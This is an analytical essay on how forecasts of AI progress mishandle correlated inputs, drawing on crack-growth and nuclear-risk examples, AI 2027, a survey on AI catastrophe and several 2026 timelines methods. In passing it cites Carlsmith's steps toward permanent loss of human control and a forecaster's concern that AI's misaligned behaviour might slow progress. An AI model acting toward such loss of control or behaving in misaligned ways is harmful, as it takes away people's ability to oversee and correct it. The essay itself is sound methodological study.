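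After two years, an AI with a one-hour horizon would reach about 11 hours if the doubling time is seven months, 48 hours if it is 131 days, and 102 hours if it is 3.6 months. Forecasters who took the seven-month figure from March 2025 and never updated it would all expect progress that is much too slow. The January 2026 release gave two doubling times from the same measurements, so two modellers could cite it and use growth rates that differ by half.

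Tadepalli's paper, dated October 27, 2026, uses METR's estimate that time horizons double every 131 days. Less than a month later, METR published a faster estimate, which raises the growth rate from 1.93 to about 2.3 a year, near the top of the range he had allowed. His conclusion barely changes, because his model already had capabilities growing more than fast enough and its weak point was efficiency. The forecast of a timelines model that extrapolates time horizons directly would change much more.

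The newest estimate is not necessarily right for every purpose. METR has changed its tasks over time, which may account for some of the shortening in its estimated doubling time.

### Is reuse a mistake?

Using the best available estimate is sound practice for a single forecaster. Few modellers could assemble a data set of 231 language models, let alone retrain old architectures as Gundlach and colleagues did, and their own guesses would probably have larger errors. Shared figures also make models easier to compare. If two models use the same rate of algorithmic progress but give dates five years apart, the difference must come from their other assumptions, which readers can then examine.

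Models that use the same estimate are not separate confirmations of it. If two models take 0.99 from Ho and colleagues and both forecast 2030, their agreement is some evidence that the date doesn't depend much on how the models differ, but it adds no evidence for the 0.99. Tadepalli makes shared sources easy to check by listing the origin of every input and the weight each source gets. Li and colleagues also give a reference, but readers have to follow it through another paper to learn that the interval concerns computer vision.

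The defence is also stronger for some inputs than for others. Ho and colleagues' estimate can fairly be called the best available, because it is based on many measurements, whose limits they described, but the 0.61 for substitutability is not based on any measurement of AI research. Each model that adopts the 0.61 makes it look more established, and a modeller who searches the literature for a sensible value will find several papers that used something close to it.

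## What happens when related parameters are treated as independent?

When a model treats related parameters as independent, its output range is too narrow if errors in those parameters push the result in the same direction, and too wide if they offset one another. This can happen even when the range for each parameter is sound, because the mistake is in how the simulation combines them.

### The rule for products and ratios

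Suppose a forecast is the product of three uncertain factors, such as the number of doublings still needed, the months each doubling takes and a multiplier for delays. Each factor is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a log standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of the draws for each factor fall between 0.37 and 2.7 times its median, and one in twenty is more than 5.2 times the median.

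Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the formula behind the effective number of experts applies again. If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of any two factors, the logarithm of the product has variance 3 + 6ρ. For a ratio of two such factors, the correlation term is subtracted, and the variance is 2 − 2ρ. The table shows how far the 95th percentile of the result lies above its median.

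| Correlation | Product of two factors | Product of three factors | One factor divided by another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 17 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 17 times | 56 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 27 times | 139 times | the same as the median |

A modeller who draws the three factors independently when their true correlation is 0.5 will report a 95th percentile of 17 times the median instead of 56 times. The reported 5th percentile will be too high by the same factor. Results above 17 times the median will appear in 5 percent of simulation runs but should appear in 12 percent.

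Correlation between the factors does not change the median of their product, so a reader who looks only at the median forecast will not notice that related factors were treated as independent. It does change the mean, which a few very large results pull above the median. The mean is 4.5 times the median if the factors are independent, 20 times at a correlation of 0.5, and 90 times if they are perfectly correlated.

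Timelines models often estimate a waiting time by dividing the remaining distance by a speed. If a flaw in the data makes both look 30 percent too large, the errors cancel and the waiting time comes out right. Drawing the two independently would overstate the forecaster's uncertainty about the waiting time. Positive correlation narrows the range of a ratio and widens the range of a product, while negative correlation does the opposite.

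### Cracks in aluminium

Engineers have tested this rule against real outcomes. In the mid-1970s Dennis Virkler, a doctoral student at Purdue University, grew cracks in 68 nominally identical aluminium specimens and counted the load cycles each crack took to reach each of 164 set lengths. Annis (2003), in *Probabilistic Life Prediction Isn't as Easy as It Looks*, used Virkler's data to check a common kind of Monte Carlo simulation.

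The standard formula for crack growth has two parameters, C and n:

logarithm of growth per cycle = C + n × logarithm of stress intensity

Annis fitted this line to each of 68 specimens, which gave him 68 pairs of C and n. C had a standard deviation of 0.143 and n of 0.165. He then simulated 1,000 specimens by drawing C and n separately from bell curves with those spreads. The simulated lifetimes varied 7.1 times as much as the lifetimes he calculated from the real pairs. The chance of failure before about 207,000 cycles was 0.1 percent based on the real pairs, but about 33 percent in the simulation.

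The two parameters had a correlation of about −0.98, because a steeper fitted line must start lower to pass through the same data. A high n therefore came with a low C, and their effects on the prediction nearly cancelled. At a stress intensity of 10, the base-10 logarithm is 1, so the formula reduces to C + n. Drawing the two parameters independently gives this sum a standard deviation of 0.22. Allowing for the correlation gives 0.037, about a sixth as much.

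Annis also tried the shortcuts engineers use when they see an absurd result. Holding one parameter at its average and varying only the other still gave a spread more than five times too large. Calculating C directly from n, as if the correlation were perfect, gave about half the true spread, because it left out the small part of C's variation that n does not determine. That part matters a great deal once the rest has cancelled. Drawing the pairs jointly, with the measured correlation, came within about 1 percent of the true spread.

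AI forecasters rarely have close to 68 pairs of measurements for calculating a correlation. But they often take two parameters from a single fitted line, such as today's time horizon and its growth rate. Errors in those two are correlated for the same reason as errors in C and n.

### Pumps that share a failure rate

Nuclear engineers have the opposite problem. Their probabilistic risk assessments multiply the probabilities of the failures that would together cause an accident, so positively correlated errors reinforce one another.

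Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps of the same type both fail. The engineers know from experience that this type of pump fails either 1 percent or 9 percent of the time, and they consider the two rates equally likely. The average is 5 percent, so treating the pumps as independent gives a 0.25 percent chance that both fail. But both pumps have the same true rate, so the chance that both fail is either 0.01 percent or 0.81 percent, which averages 0.41 percent. The two estimates are linked even if neither pump affects the other, because the engineers are uncertain about a rate that both pumps share.

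Nuclear engineers call the dependence between failure rates estimated from the same data the state-of-knowledge correlation. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the US electricity industry's research institute, explains that in each run of the simulation, the analyst should draw one failure rate from the distribution and use it for every component whose rate came from the same data. This assumes a correlation of 1 between those rates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects companies that submit risk models to include the effect or justify treating it as negligible.

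The effect grows quickly with uncertainty. Suppose the failure rate is lognormal and its 95th percentile is three times its median. Two components that share this rate then fail together 1.6 times as often as they would if their rates were independent. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the ratio is 7 for two components and about 360 for three.

Treating related parameters as independent usually changes the estimated total risk of a nuclear plant only slightly. EPRI found that including the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10 percent in several sample models. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, gives two reasons. Many unrelated kinds of accident contribute to the total, and plants increasingly use their own data for each group of components, so fewer components share an estimate. The correlation matters more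 for accidents that require several similar parts to fail, such as two valves rupturing together. Ignoring it makes these accidents look rarer than they are, so analysts can wrongly discard them as too rare to matter.

Forecasts of AI progress don't have this protection. A takeoff model usually multiplies or divides a handful of numbers, so it lacks the hundreds of unrelated contributions that would dilute an error in two of them.

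Some nuclear analysts have objected to the practice. Wilson and Hunt (2000) argued that full correlation is overly conservative, and that treating the data as uncorrelated is more realistic but still conservative. The dispute depends partly on what the range of failure rates describes. It may describe uncertainty about a single rate that all the pumps share, as in the example above, or real differences between pumps, some of which are older or worse maintained than others. If it describes real differences, knowing one pump's rate helps little in estimating another's, so separate draws are right, and the 1-or-9-percent example would give 0.25 percent.

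### Adding up the gaps in AI 2027

AI 2027 built correlation into one of its models from the start. The model estimates when AI will master a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to close the gaps between such an AI and a superhuman coder. These gaps include handling large codebases, working without outside feedback and becoming fast and cheap enough. The forecasters drew the gap sizes with a positive correlation because they thought the difficulties of achieving the different abilities were probably correlated. If AI research turns out to be harder than expected in one respect, it may well be harder in others.

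The model adds the gaps instead of multiplying them, which changes the effect of correlation. Eli Lifland's estimates for six of the gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, show how:

| Gap | Median | Range with 80 percent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 |
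| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 1 to 48 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 1 to 30 |

(A seventh gap, for the length of tasks, comes from a separate simulation.)

If the six gaps moved together perfectly, they would all be at their lower limits in the same runs. The total would then be 4.3 months or less in 10 percent of runs, and its median would be 24.5 months, the sum of the six medians. If the gaps were independent, the total would be 4.3 months or less in fewer than 3 percent of runs, because all six gaps are under 4.3 months in only 3 percent of runs, and in some of those their sum exceeds 4.3 months.

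Treating the gaps as independent would also make the median forecast later. In 47 percent of independent runs, at least one gap is longer than 24.5 months. Adding the other gaps takes the total past 24.5 months in more than half of the runs, so the median must be higher than that. The average total is about 68 months whether or not the gaps are independent.

The positive correlation therefore makes the middle forecast earlier and a very early superhuman coder more likely. This was one of the assumptions that mattered for the title year of AI 2027. A critic who accepts every range in the table but expects the gaps to be unrelated should consider arrival by 2027 less likely.

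### Mixing people's answers about AI catastrophe

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, shows what can happen when the correlated inputs are people's opinions. A health economist posted it on the EA Forum under the name Froolow as an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The Fund had estimated about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented, and it offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind.

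Froolow used a model by Joseph Carlsmith that divides the path to catastrophe into six steps. The steps include people having strong incentives to build advanced AI and safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI that looks attractive, and they end with the permanent loss of human control. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and multiplying all six gives the overall risk. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

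Froolow then borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. The method builds an artificial respondent by picking one person's answer at random for each step, so the answers can come from different people. Froolow built 5,000 artificial respondents this way and multiplied each one's six answers.

Just over half of the results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were above 50 percent. The geometric mean was 1.6 percent, which Froolow presented as the community's best guess once uncertainty was handled properly. He argued that people overlook how much a single low answer can reduce a product, since no later answer can raise it. He also warned that the method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

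Suppose overall risk is the product of six step probabilities, and there are only two respondents, a pessimist who answers 90 percent to every step and an optimist who answers 30 percent. The pessimist's overall risk is 53 percent and the optimist's is 0.07 percent, so their average is 27 percent. If each step's answer is instead drawn at random from the two respondents, the average falls to 4.7 percent, because the chance of drawing six pessimistic answers is only one in 64. The geometric mean is 2.0 percent either way, because it depends only on the average logarithm of the answers and not on who gave which answer.

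In the comments, a reader proposed a test. If people's answers to the six steps were unrelated, it would not matter whether Froolow mixed them or multiplied each person's own answers together. He ran the comparison:

| How the answers were combined | Geometric mean | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed across people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The simple mean nearly doubled, as expected if people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. The geometric mean also rose, though it did not change in the two-person example. One reason is that Froolow averaged odds instead of probabilities, which gives high risks extra weight. Another is that some respondents skipped questions, so the two rows do not use exactly the same data.

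Froolow replied that correlation might be lowering his result by about 50 percent. He thought this was too large to ignore but too small to invalidate the approach, and argued that it was no "showstopper" when the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude. This is a fair defence of the geometric mean, but a weaker one of the simple mean, which a grant-maker would use to decide how much to pay to reduce the risk. If a risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent, fair betting odds correspond to 25 percent, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent. The simple mean went from 9.6 to 17.3 percent, which is close to the 15 percent that the Fund already believed.

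Froolow also merged some steps, reducing the model from six steps to four, and found that the geometric mean hardly changed. He later cited this as evidence that correlation between some steps did not fundamentally alter his conclusions. This is weak evidence, because the geometric mean is the summary least able to reveal correlation and would have stayed about the same even if the merged steps had been strongly related.

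The objection doesn't undermine his broader argument that the average hides a split between low-risk and high-risk worlds, because correlation produces more very low and very high risks. But with only 42 respondents, a simple mean depends heavily on the few who gave high answers to every step.

### Do the answers go together because the world does?

The comparison shows that people's answers were related, but not why. Froolow calculated the correlations between steps and found more of them than chance would produce, though most involved the step about whether safe AI is hard to build. More were positive than negative, which he took as some evidence for a "general factor of optimism" that a commenter had suggested.

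If general optimism explains the pattern, the correlation comes from the respondents. A gloomy person's answers would all be too high, and multiplying six of them would compound the error. Keeping each person's answers together would preserve these compounded errors, while mixing answers across people, or averaging the answers to each step before multiplying, would prevent one person's errors from compounding.

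The steps in a forecast may be related. If AI turns out to be far more powerful than expected, companies will have stronger incentives to use it, give it more access to important systems, and find it harder to stop. A respondent who expects powerful AI should therefore give high answers to all three questions, and one who expects modest AI should give low answers. Combining answers from both describes a world that neither expects, in which AI is powerful for one question and modest for the next.

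The survey's wording is another reason to keep each respondent's answers together. Respondents had to assume at each step that the earlier steps had happened. Someone who expects safe AI to be easy must therefore imagine being wrong about that before answering the next question, and may conclude that the world is more dangerous than they thought, while someone who expected difficulty all along has nothing to revise. Their later answers are conditional on different views of the world, so exchanging them is not like exchanging two measurements of the same thing.

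Both explanations are probably partly right, and each implies a different correction. A survey that asks each person once cannot separate them, but asking the same people to answer under stated scenarios, such as very powerful or only modestly powerful AI, would help. If answers were still correlated within a scenario, temperament would be the more likely explanation.

### Six inputs and one threshold

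Tadepalli's simulation of a software intelligence explosion raises the same problem in a newer form, and shows that treating related inputs as independent can sometimes do little harm. His model requires two conditions, or "legs", to hold at once. AI must become cheap to run quickly enough, or there will be too few automated researchers. It must also take over more kinds of research task quickly enough, or the tasks that only people can do will hold everything up. He expresses each leg as a return that has to be greater than 1. The efficiency returns are his estimate of r, efficiency growth divided by research input growth. The other leg has a longer formula:

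capability returns = (tail index × software share × time-horizon growth) ÷ ((1 − σ) × research input growth)

The tail index measures how quickly the amount of work decreases as tasks get longer. At the central value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that previously only humans could do. The software share is the fraction of time-horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more compute. The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

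Tadepalli gave each of the six inputs a range and drew them 200,000 times, independently of one another "since they come from unrelated data sources". The efficiency leg held in 56 percent of draws, the capability leg in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. He cautions that the 49 percent is a share of draws, not the probability of an explosion.

The stated reason for independence is not quite right, because the tail index, the software share and time-horizon growth all rest on METR's time-horizon work. The tail index and time-horizon growth even use the same suite of tasks. If the human working times for the longer tasks are too high, the work seems to thin out too slowly, which lowers the tail index, and AI's time horizon seems to grow too fast. These errors offset each other, wholly or in part, when the formula multiplies the inputs. Independent draws would therefore make the range too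 wide, as in the crack-growth case.

The software share probably has the opposite effect. If researchers know fairly well how much of the growth in time horizons comes from extra compute, any growth beyond what they expected must come from software, which raises the software share. At Tadepalli's central values, software contributes 0.89 of the yearly growth rate of 1.93. If total growth were instead at the top of his range, 2.36, and compute's contribution stayed the same, software would contribute 1.32. Independent draws would leave the software share unchanged on average, so software would contribute only about 1.09. Ignoring this link makes his range too narrow.

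### How far could dependence move the result?

The result depends only on whether each draw meets a threshold, which limits how much dependence between the two legs can change it. However strong the dependence, both legs hold in between 41 and 56 percent of draws. The efficiency leg holds in 56 percent, so both can hold in at most 56 percent. The capability leg fails in 15 percent. If all of those failures fell on draws where the efficiency leg holds, both would still hold in 41 percent.

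The 49 percent already includes one link between the legs, because both formulas divide by research input growth and Tadepalli uses the same draw in each. If the legs were independent, both would hold in just under 48 percent of draws (56 percent of 85 percent). The shared input therefore adds about one percentage point.

Dependence among the inputs of a single leg, however, could change the 56 and the 85 themselves. In a rough calculation that treats the logarithm of each leg's returns as normally distributed, the capability leg would hold in about 80 percent of draws if the three METR-based inputs rose and fell together perfectly. It would hold in about 92 percent if errors in the tail index fully offset errors in the other two.

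The parameters in the efficiency leg may also be linked. In Tadepalli's own model, faster growth in research input produces faster efficiency growth, so learning that research input grew faster than expected gives some reason to raise the estimate of efficiency growth. Because the formula divides one by the other, ignoring this link makes the range too wide. With a perfect positive correlation, the 95 percent range for efficiency returns would shrink from 0.45 to 2.52 down to about 0.7 to 1.7. The share of draws above 1 would rise only from 56 to about 62 percent, because the median, 1.07, is so close to that threshold. With a perfect negative correlation, the share would be about 55 percent.

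| Links allowed | Efficiency leg | Capability leg | Both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shared research input growth | 56% | 85% | 49% |
| Any link between the legs | 56% | 85% | 41–56% |
| Also any link among the three METR-based inputs | 56% | about 80–92% | about 36–56% |
| Also any link between efficiency growth and research input growth | about 55–62% | about 80–92% | about 35–62% |

The last row shows the widest limits, and only an implausible set of correlations would reach either end. Even with those limits, a reader would draw much the same conclusion as Tadepalli, that an explosion is plausible but uncertain.

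His sensitivity analysis supports the same conclusion. He calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs would disappear if researchers learned the true value of one input. The figure is 45 percent for efficiency growth and 11 percent for research input growth. For the METR-based inputs, it is 2 percent for the tail index, 1 percent for the software share and zero, to the nearest percent, for time-horizon growth. These shares assume that the inputs are independent. If the three METR-based inputs were related, learning one would also tell researchers something about the others. Still, the three would have to matter far more than these shares suggest for their shared origin to change the result much.

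The choice of central values and ranges matters more than the correlations do. Tadepalli's central estimates give capability returns of 3.45, but the median of his draws is 2.01, mostly because the ranges for the tail index and σ extend further below their central values than above them. For efficiency, the median would be 1.26 without the lowest of his four estimates of efficiency growth. If the range stayed proportionally as wide, the efficiency leg would then hold in about 70 percent of draws instead of 56, a larger increase than any correlation in the table can produce.

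## When several forecasting methods agree, how much more confident should we be?

Agreement should make us only a little more confident if the methods share most of their inputs. It shows that the answer does not depend much on how the methods differ, but it is no evidence about what they have in common. The AI Futures Project offers the best-documented cases because it has published several methods side by side since 2025 and revised them often enough for outsiders to track the changes.

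### Three dates from one model

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive using three methods, based on coding uplift, the leading AI company's revenue and METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for each method before seeing the results. He was struck that all three "gave basically the same answer, independently". He took this as some reason for more confidence and made his final forecast slightly narrower than the model's.

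The three methods are settings of one model. It projects computing power and staff, calculates how fast effective compute will grow, and accounts for AI speeding up the research. Each method sets only the amount of effective compute needed to reach an Automated Coder.

- In the time-horizon method, the forecaster guesses which horizon an Automated Coder would have, and the trend gives the effective compute at which AI reaches it.
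- The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score that the model treats as a stand-in for the logarithm of effective compute. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year of progress. The forecaster guesses the revenue of a company that has just built an Automated Coder.
- In the uplift method, the forecaster supplies today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model infers the finishing line.

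| | Coding uplift | Revenue | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Staff surveys at Anthropic | Anthropic's revenue | METR's tests of models from many companies |
| Finishing line | Inferred, about 32x in the median case | A guessed revenue | A guessed horizon |
| Today's uplift (2x for Kokotajlo) | Used | Used | Used |
| Projections of compute and staff | Same | Same | Same |
| Who chose the parameters | Same forecaster | Same forecaster | Same forecaster |

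Today's uplift matters even in the revenue and time-horizon methods, because the model uses it to calibrate how much coding AI has already automated.

A small error in the shared model's estimate of today's growth in effective compute hardly moves the forecast date, because all three trends run in calendar time and the threshold shifts to match. Errors about how the pace will change do not cancel out in this way. Suppose each method puts the Automated Coder 20 months away at today's pace. If progress then runs at 1.25 times that pace, the wait is 16 months, and if a shortage of chips cuts it to 0.8 times, the wait is 25 months. The two scenarios differ by nine months, but the three methods agree with each other in both. Halstead warned that the compute and staff projections were rough and that nobody had updated them since December.

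The methods also share the forecaster's judgment. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected a slowdown and used a middle estimate of five to seven times a year. At those rates a tenfold rise takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12. The time-horizon method leaves even more room for judgment. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo's median had been mid-2028 since April. Someone who expects 2028 and has to choose such a parameter will find values that give a date near 2028 reasonable, even when choosing honestly.

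The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

The agreement is still some evidence, because Anthropic's revenue would be unaffected if its employees exaggerated in surveys how much AI helps them. If the uplift method had given 2028 and the revenue method 2035, there would have been good reason to suspect the surveys. But revenue has its own distortions, since it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company sets aside for customers.

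Kokotajlo also counted a fourth method, which compares real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it would arrive in early 2028. He called this another interesting convergence. The 60 percent figure gives the closer match to the spring 2028 date from his simple uplift model, but his group's own preliminary measurement was 75 percent. That measurement also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58 to 66 percent when they averaged over categories of prediction, and a mean of 75 percent or a median of 84 percent when they used individual predictions. The same team wrote the scenario against which this method measures progress, and coding uplift is one of the quantities it compares.

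Lifland and Halstead saw the same agreement but moved the other way, towards later dates. Lifland pushed his dates back to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, giving 2030 when his model's median was December 2028, and he now thought 2030 looked more accurate. Halstead cut his probability from 70 to 60 percent for January 2030 and from nearly 90 to 80 percent for January 2035, partly because AI's poor judgment or misaligned behaviour might become the bottleneck and slow the uplift trend.

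### What the gap between methods measures

Suppose each method typically misses the true date by three years, and 80 percent of the average squared error comes from a mistake that all the methods share. The average squared error is 9, of which 7.2 is shared and 1.8 is specific to each method. Subtracting one method's date from another's cancels the shared part, so the difference has a variance of 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, and two methods typically lie 1.9 years apart. Averaging three methods divides only the 1.8 by three, which reduces the average squared error to 7.2 + 0.6 = 7.8. The average is therefore typically off by 2.8 years, compared with 3 for a single method.

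The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of squared error in common | Typical gap between two methods | Typical miss of the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 3.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 80% | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 95% | 0.9 years | 2.9 years |

As the methods share more of their error, their forecasts agree more closely, but their average becomes less accurate. A reader who judges accuracy by the gap between methods would therefore trust the bottom row most, even though its average is the least accurate.

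Even when forecasting methods share no error, their agreement adds less confidence than people expect. If each method's error follows a bell curve of known width, the average of three independent methods is typically off by 1.7 years, whether their dates are close together or far apart. Close dates should make us more confident only when we are unsure how large the errors are, because small errors make close dates more likely.

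Suppose a forecaster averages the dates from three methods that share no errors, and thinks the methods' separate errors are equally likely to be all around one year or all around five. If the three dates come out almost identical, that result is about 25 times as likely with small errors as with large ones. The forecaster should now be 96 percent sure that the errors are small, and the expected miss of the average falls from 2.1 years to 0.8. If the methods also have a shared error that is typically 2.7 years, the same agreement reduces the expected miss only from 3.4 years to 2.8, because agreement between the methods doesn't reduce the error they share.

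Given these numbers, Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence was about right. Treating the three answers as independent is more doubtful, and would justify a much larger increase.

### Two methods that moved together

In April 2025, AI 2027 also used two methods to forecast a superhuman coder. The time-horizon method extended METR's trend until it reached the horizon such an AI would need. The gaps method added up the time needed to close the gaps left after AI masters RE-Bench. Lifland's median was August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second. To a casual reader, these would look like two different approaches that both pointed to 2027 or 2028.

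The two methods shared several inputs. The largest of Lifland's seven gaps, 18 months of progress at the 2024 pace, came from the same time-horizon extrapolation that the other method used. Both methods gave a 45 percent chance that successive doublings of the time horizon would speed up by themselves. They also used the same allowance for AI speeding up research along the way and the same estimate of how far companies' private models are ahead of their public ones.

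In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods after feedback from a reader, Peter Johnson. The time-horizon median moved 18 months later, to February 2029, and the gaps median moved 15 months later, to March 2030. The appendix lists how much each change contributed, in months:

| Change | Time-horizon method | Gaps method |
|---|---|---|
| Better modelling of diminishing returns to software research | +13 | +8 |
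| Chance of accelerating doublings rises with the time horizon | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50 to 55 percent | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of staff growth | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of compute growth | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings accelerate | +1 | +1 |

(The changes do not add up exactly to the totals, because each figure comes from a separate set of 5,000 simulations.)

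The change that most affected both methods corrected a part they shared. The old version applied a speed-up to software progress. The new one calculated the combined research effort from people and computing power, and assumed that each doubling of that effort gives the same amount of progress.

The two medians were 16 months apart before the revision and 13 months apart afterwards, although both had moved by more than a year. Nobody could have predicted those shifts from the gap between the medians. Each shift was within two months of their average, which suggests that nearly all of the correction was common to both methods. One revision is a small sample, and a revision of shared code was bound to move both methods, but agreement between them could not have revealed a shared error of this kind.

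The forecasters later found an error in another part their models shared, the multiplier for how much AI speeds up research. The multiplier was meant to rise from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The gain above 1 was supposed to grow exponentially, so halfway there the multiplier should have been 1.87. The code applied the exponential to the whole multiplier instead and got 3.06. This exaggerated AI's help, so the original date was too early. The forecasters disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it had shifted the model's median by about nine months.

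A computational physicist who reviewed the code in mid-2025 had already run the speed-up formula back to 2022 and found a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down. The intended formula can never give a multiplier below 1, because the multiplier approaches 1 as the gain from AI shrinks towards zero.

His main objection was to the accelerating curve. In the original model, the first doubling of the time horizon on this curve took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever AI's horizon is today and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. Another reader tested this by setting the starting horizon to 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes. The simulation's median arrival date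 moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still mid-2026.

He also found that the gaps method's code contained no RE-Bench scores. The write-up fitted a curve to the scores to estimate when AI would master the benchmark, but the forecasters then entered their own dates, which differed considerably from the curve's. This matters for independence because the benchmark was the main evidence that the gaps method had and the time-horizon method lacked.

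Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, awarded the critic a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. He defended adjusting fitted curves by judgment, arguing that nobody has enough data to forecast such an AI by extrapolation alone. He also said the main conclusion had survived, because the revised models still gave a roughly 25 to 40 percent chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027, and more than 10 percent even without the accelerating curve. He said he had tried not to choose parameters to fit prior beliefs but had probably done so implicitly to some extent, and he agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts. But he added that the modelling had changed minds, including Kokotajlo's, whose median moved later to 2028 largely because of it.

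In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. By the forecasters' later judgment, the part that the two old methods shared had therefore produced an error much larger than the 16-month gap between them.

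### Robustness in biology and climate science

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several models that simplify the world in different ways all produce it. The ecologist Richard Levins made the classic case for trusting such results in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every model of an animal population leaves something out, so one model's result could come from what it leaves out. If several models share a biological assumption but leave out different things, and all give the same result, that result probably follows from the shared assumption.

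In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober asked why agreement among models should make us more confident in a result. If at least one of the models is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But scientists usually know that all their models are false, and a result common to several false models may come from a false assumption they share.

Levins's argument holds up better if read narrowly, as a test of which assumptions a result depends on. The three August methods measure AI's abilities by uplift, revenue and time horizons, and keep everything else fixed. Their agreement shows that the date does not depend much on which measure the forecaster chooses. Testing the rest of the model would require a different projection of compute or a different account of how AI speeds up research.

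The philosopher Wendy Parker examined in 2011 what scientists may conclude when climate models agree. She found that agreement among the models of that time did not by itself show that a prediction was likely to be true, or that scientists should be significantly more confident in it. Agreement is weaker evidence the more likely the models would be to agree on a false prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives a date a 50 percent chance of being right, and three methods would agree on it 90 percent of the time if it were right. If they would agree on it only 20 percent of the time when it is wrong, their agreement should raise the forecaster's confidence to 82 percent. If they would agree on it 80 percent of the time when it is wrong, because they share a model, the forecaster's confidence should rise only to 53 percent.

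Climate scientists can estimate how much their models overlap because they can compare simulations of the twentieth century with thermometer and satellite records. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler did this for 24 leading climate models. They concluded that the group held as much information as about 7.5 to 9 independent models, depending on how they counted. Some of the 24 came from the same research centre or shared code, but the similarity extended to all of the models.

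By the formula for the effective number of experts, 24 climate models that count as 7.5 to 9 independent models have an average error correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10. At that correlation, adding more models of the same kind could never raise the effective number above about 10 to 14. Three forecasting methods that share 80 percent of their squared error count as 1.15 independent methods. No one can calculate the true figure for the August methods, because that would require comparing their forecasts with outcomes on many past dates. But the climate models counted as only about a third of their number, even though they came from many teams and much of their physics code was written separately. Three settings of one model, chosen by one person, should be less independent than the climate models were.

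### Six methods in November

Within three months, a report from METR provided a test of the August agreement. METR's central estimate was that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. From the report, Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7x speed-up, which their August forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance. If METR is right, the forecasts were wrong about how fast AI speeds up research. All three August methods relied on the same account of that, so their agreement could not have exposed the error.

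In August Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that an AI able to replace a company's research staff, which the group calls a "superhuman AI researcher", would arrive before 2029. The group supported its November forecast of 2027 with six methods:

| Method | What it relies on | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent pace of progress, in a simplified AI Futures Model | July or September 2027 |
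| Labour uplift | People's reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Growth in how much each point on the capabilities index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | The assumption that a software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
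| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulation runs that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

Six methods give dates within about a year and a half of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because most of them rely on METR's report about Anthropic or on Anthropic's own data. They also take the 1.7x acceleration from AI as given. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3x and 3x. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration in logarithmic terms, METR's central estimate gives 1.7x for AI alone, and its range gives about 1.2x to 2.4x. The gaps between the six dates do not reflect this uncertainty, because an error in the 1.7x would move several of the dates together.

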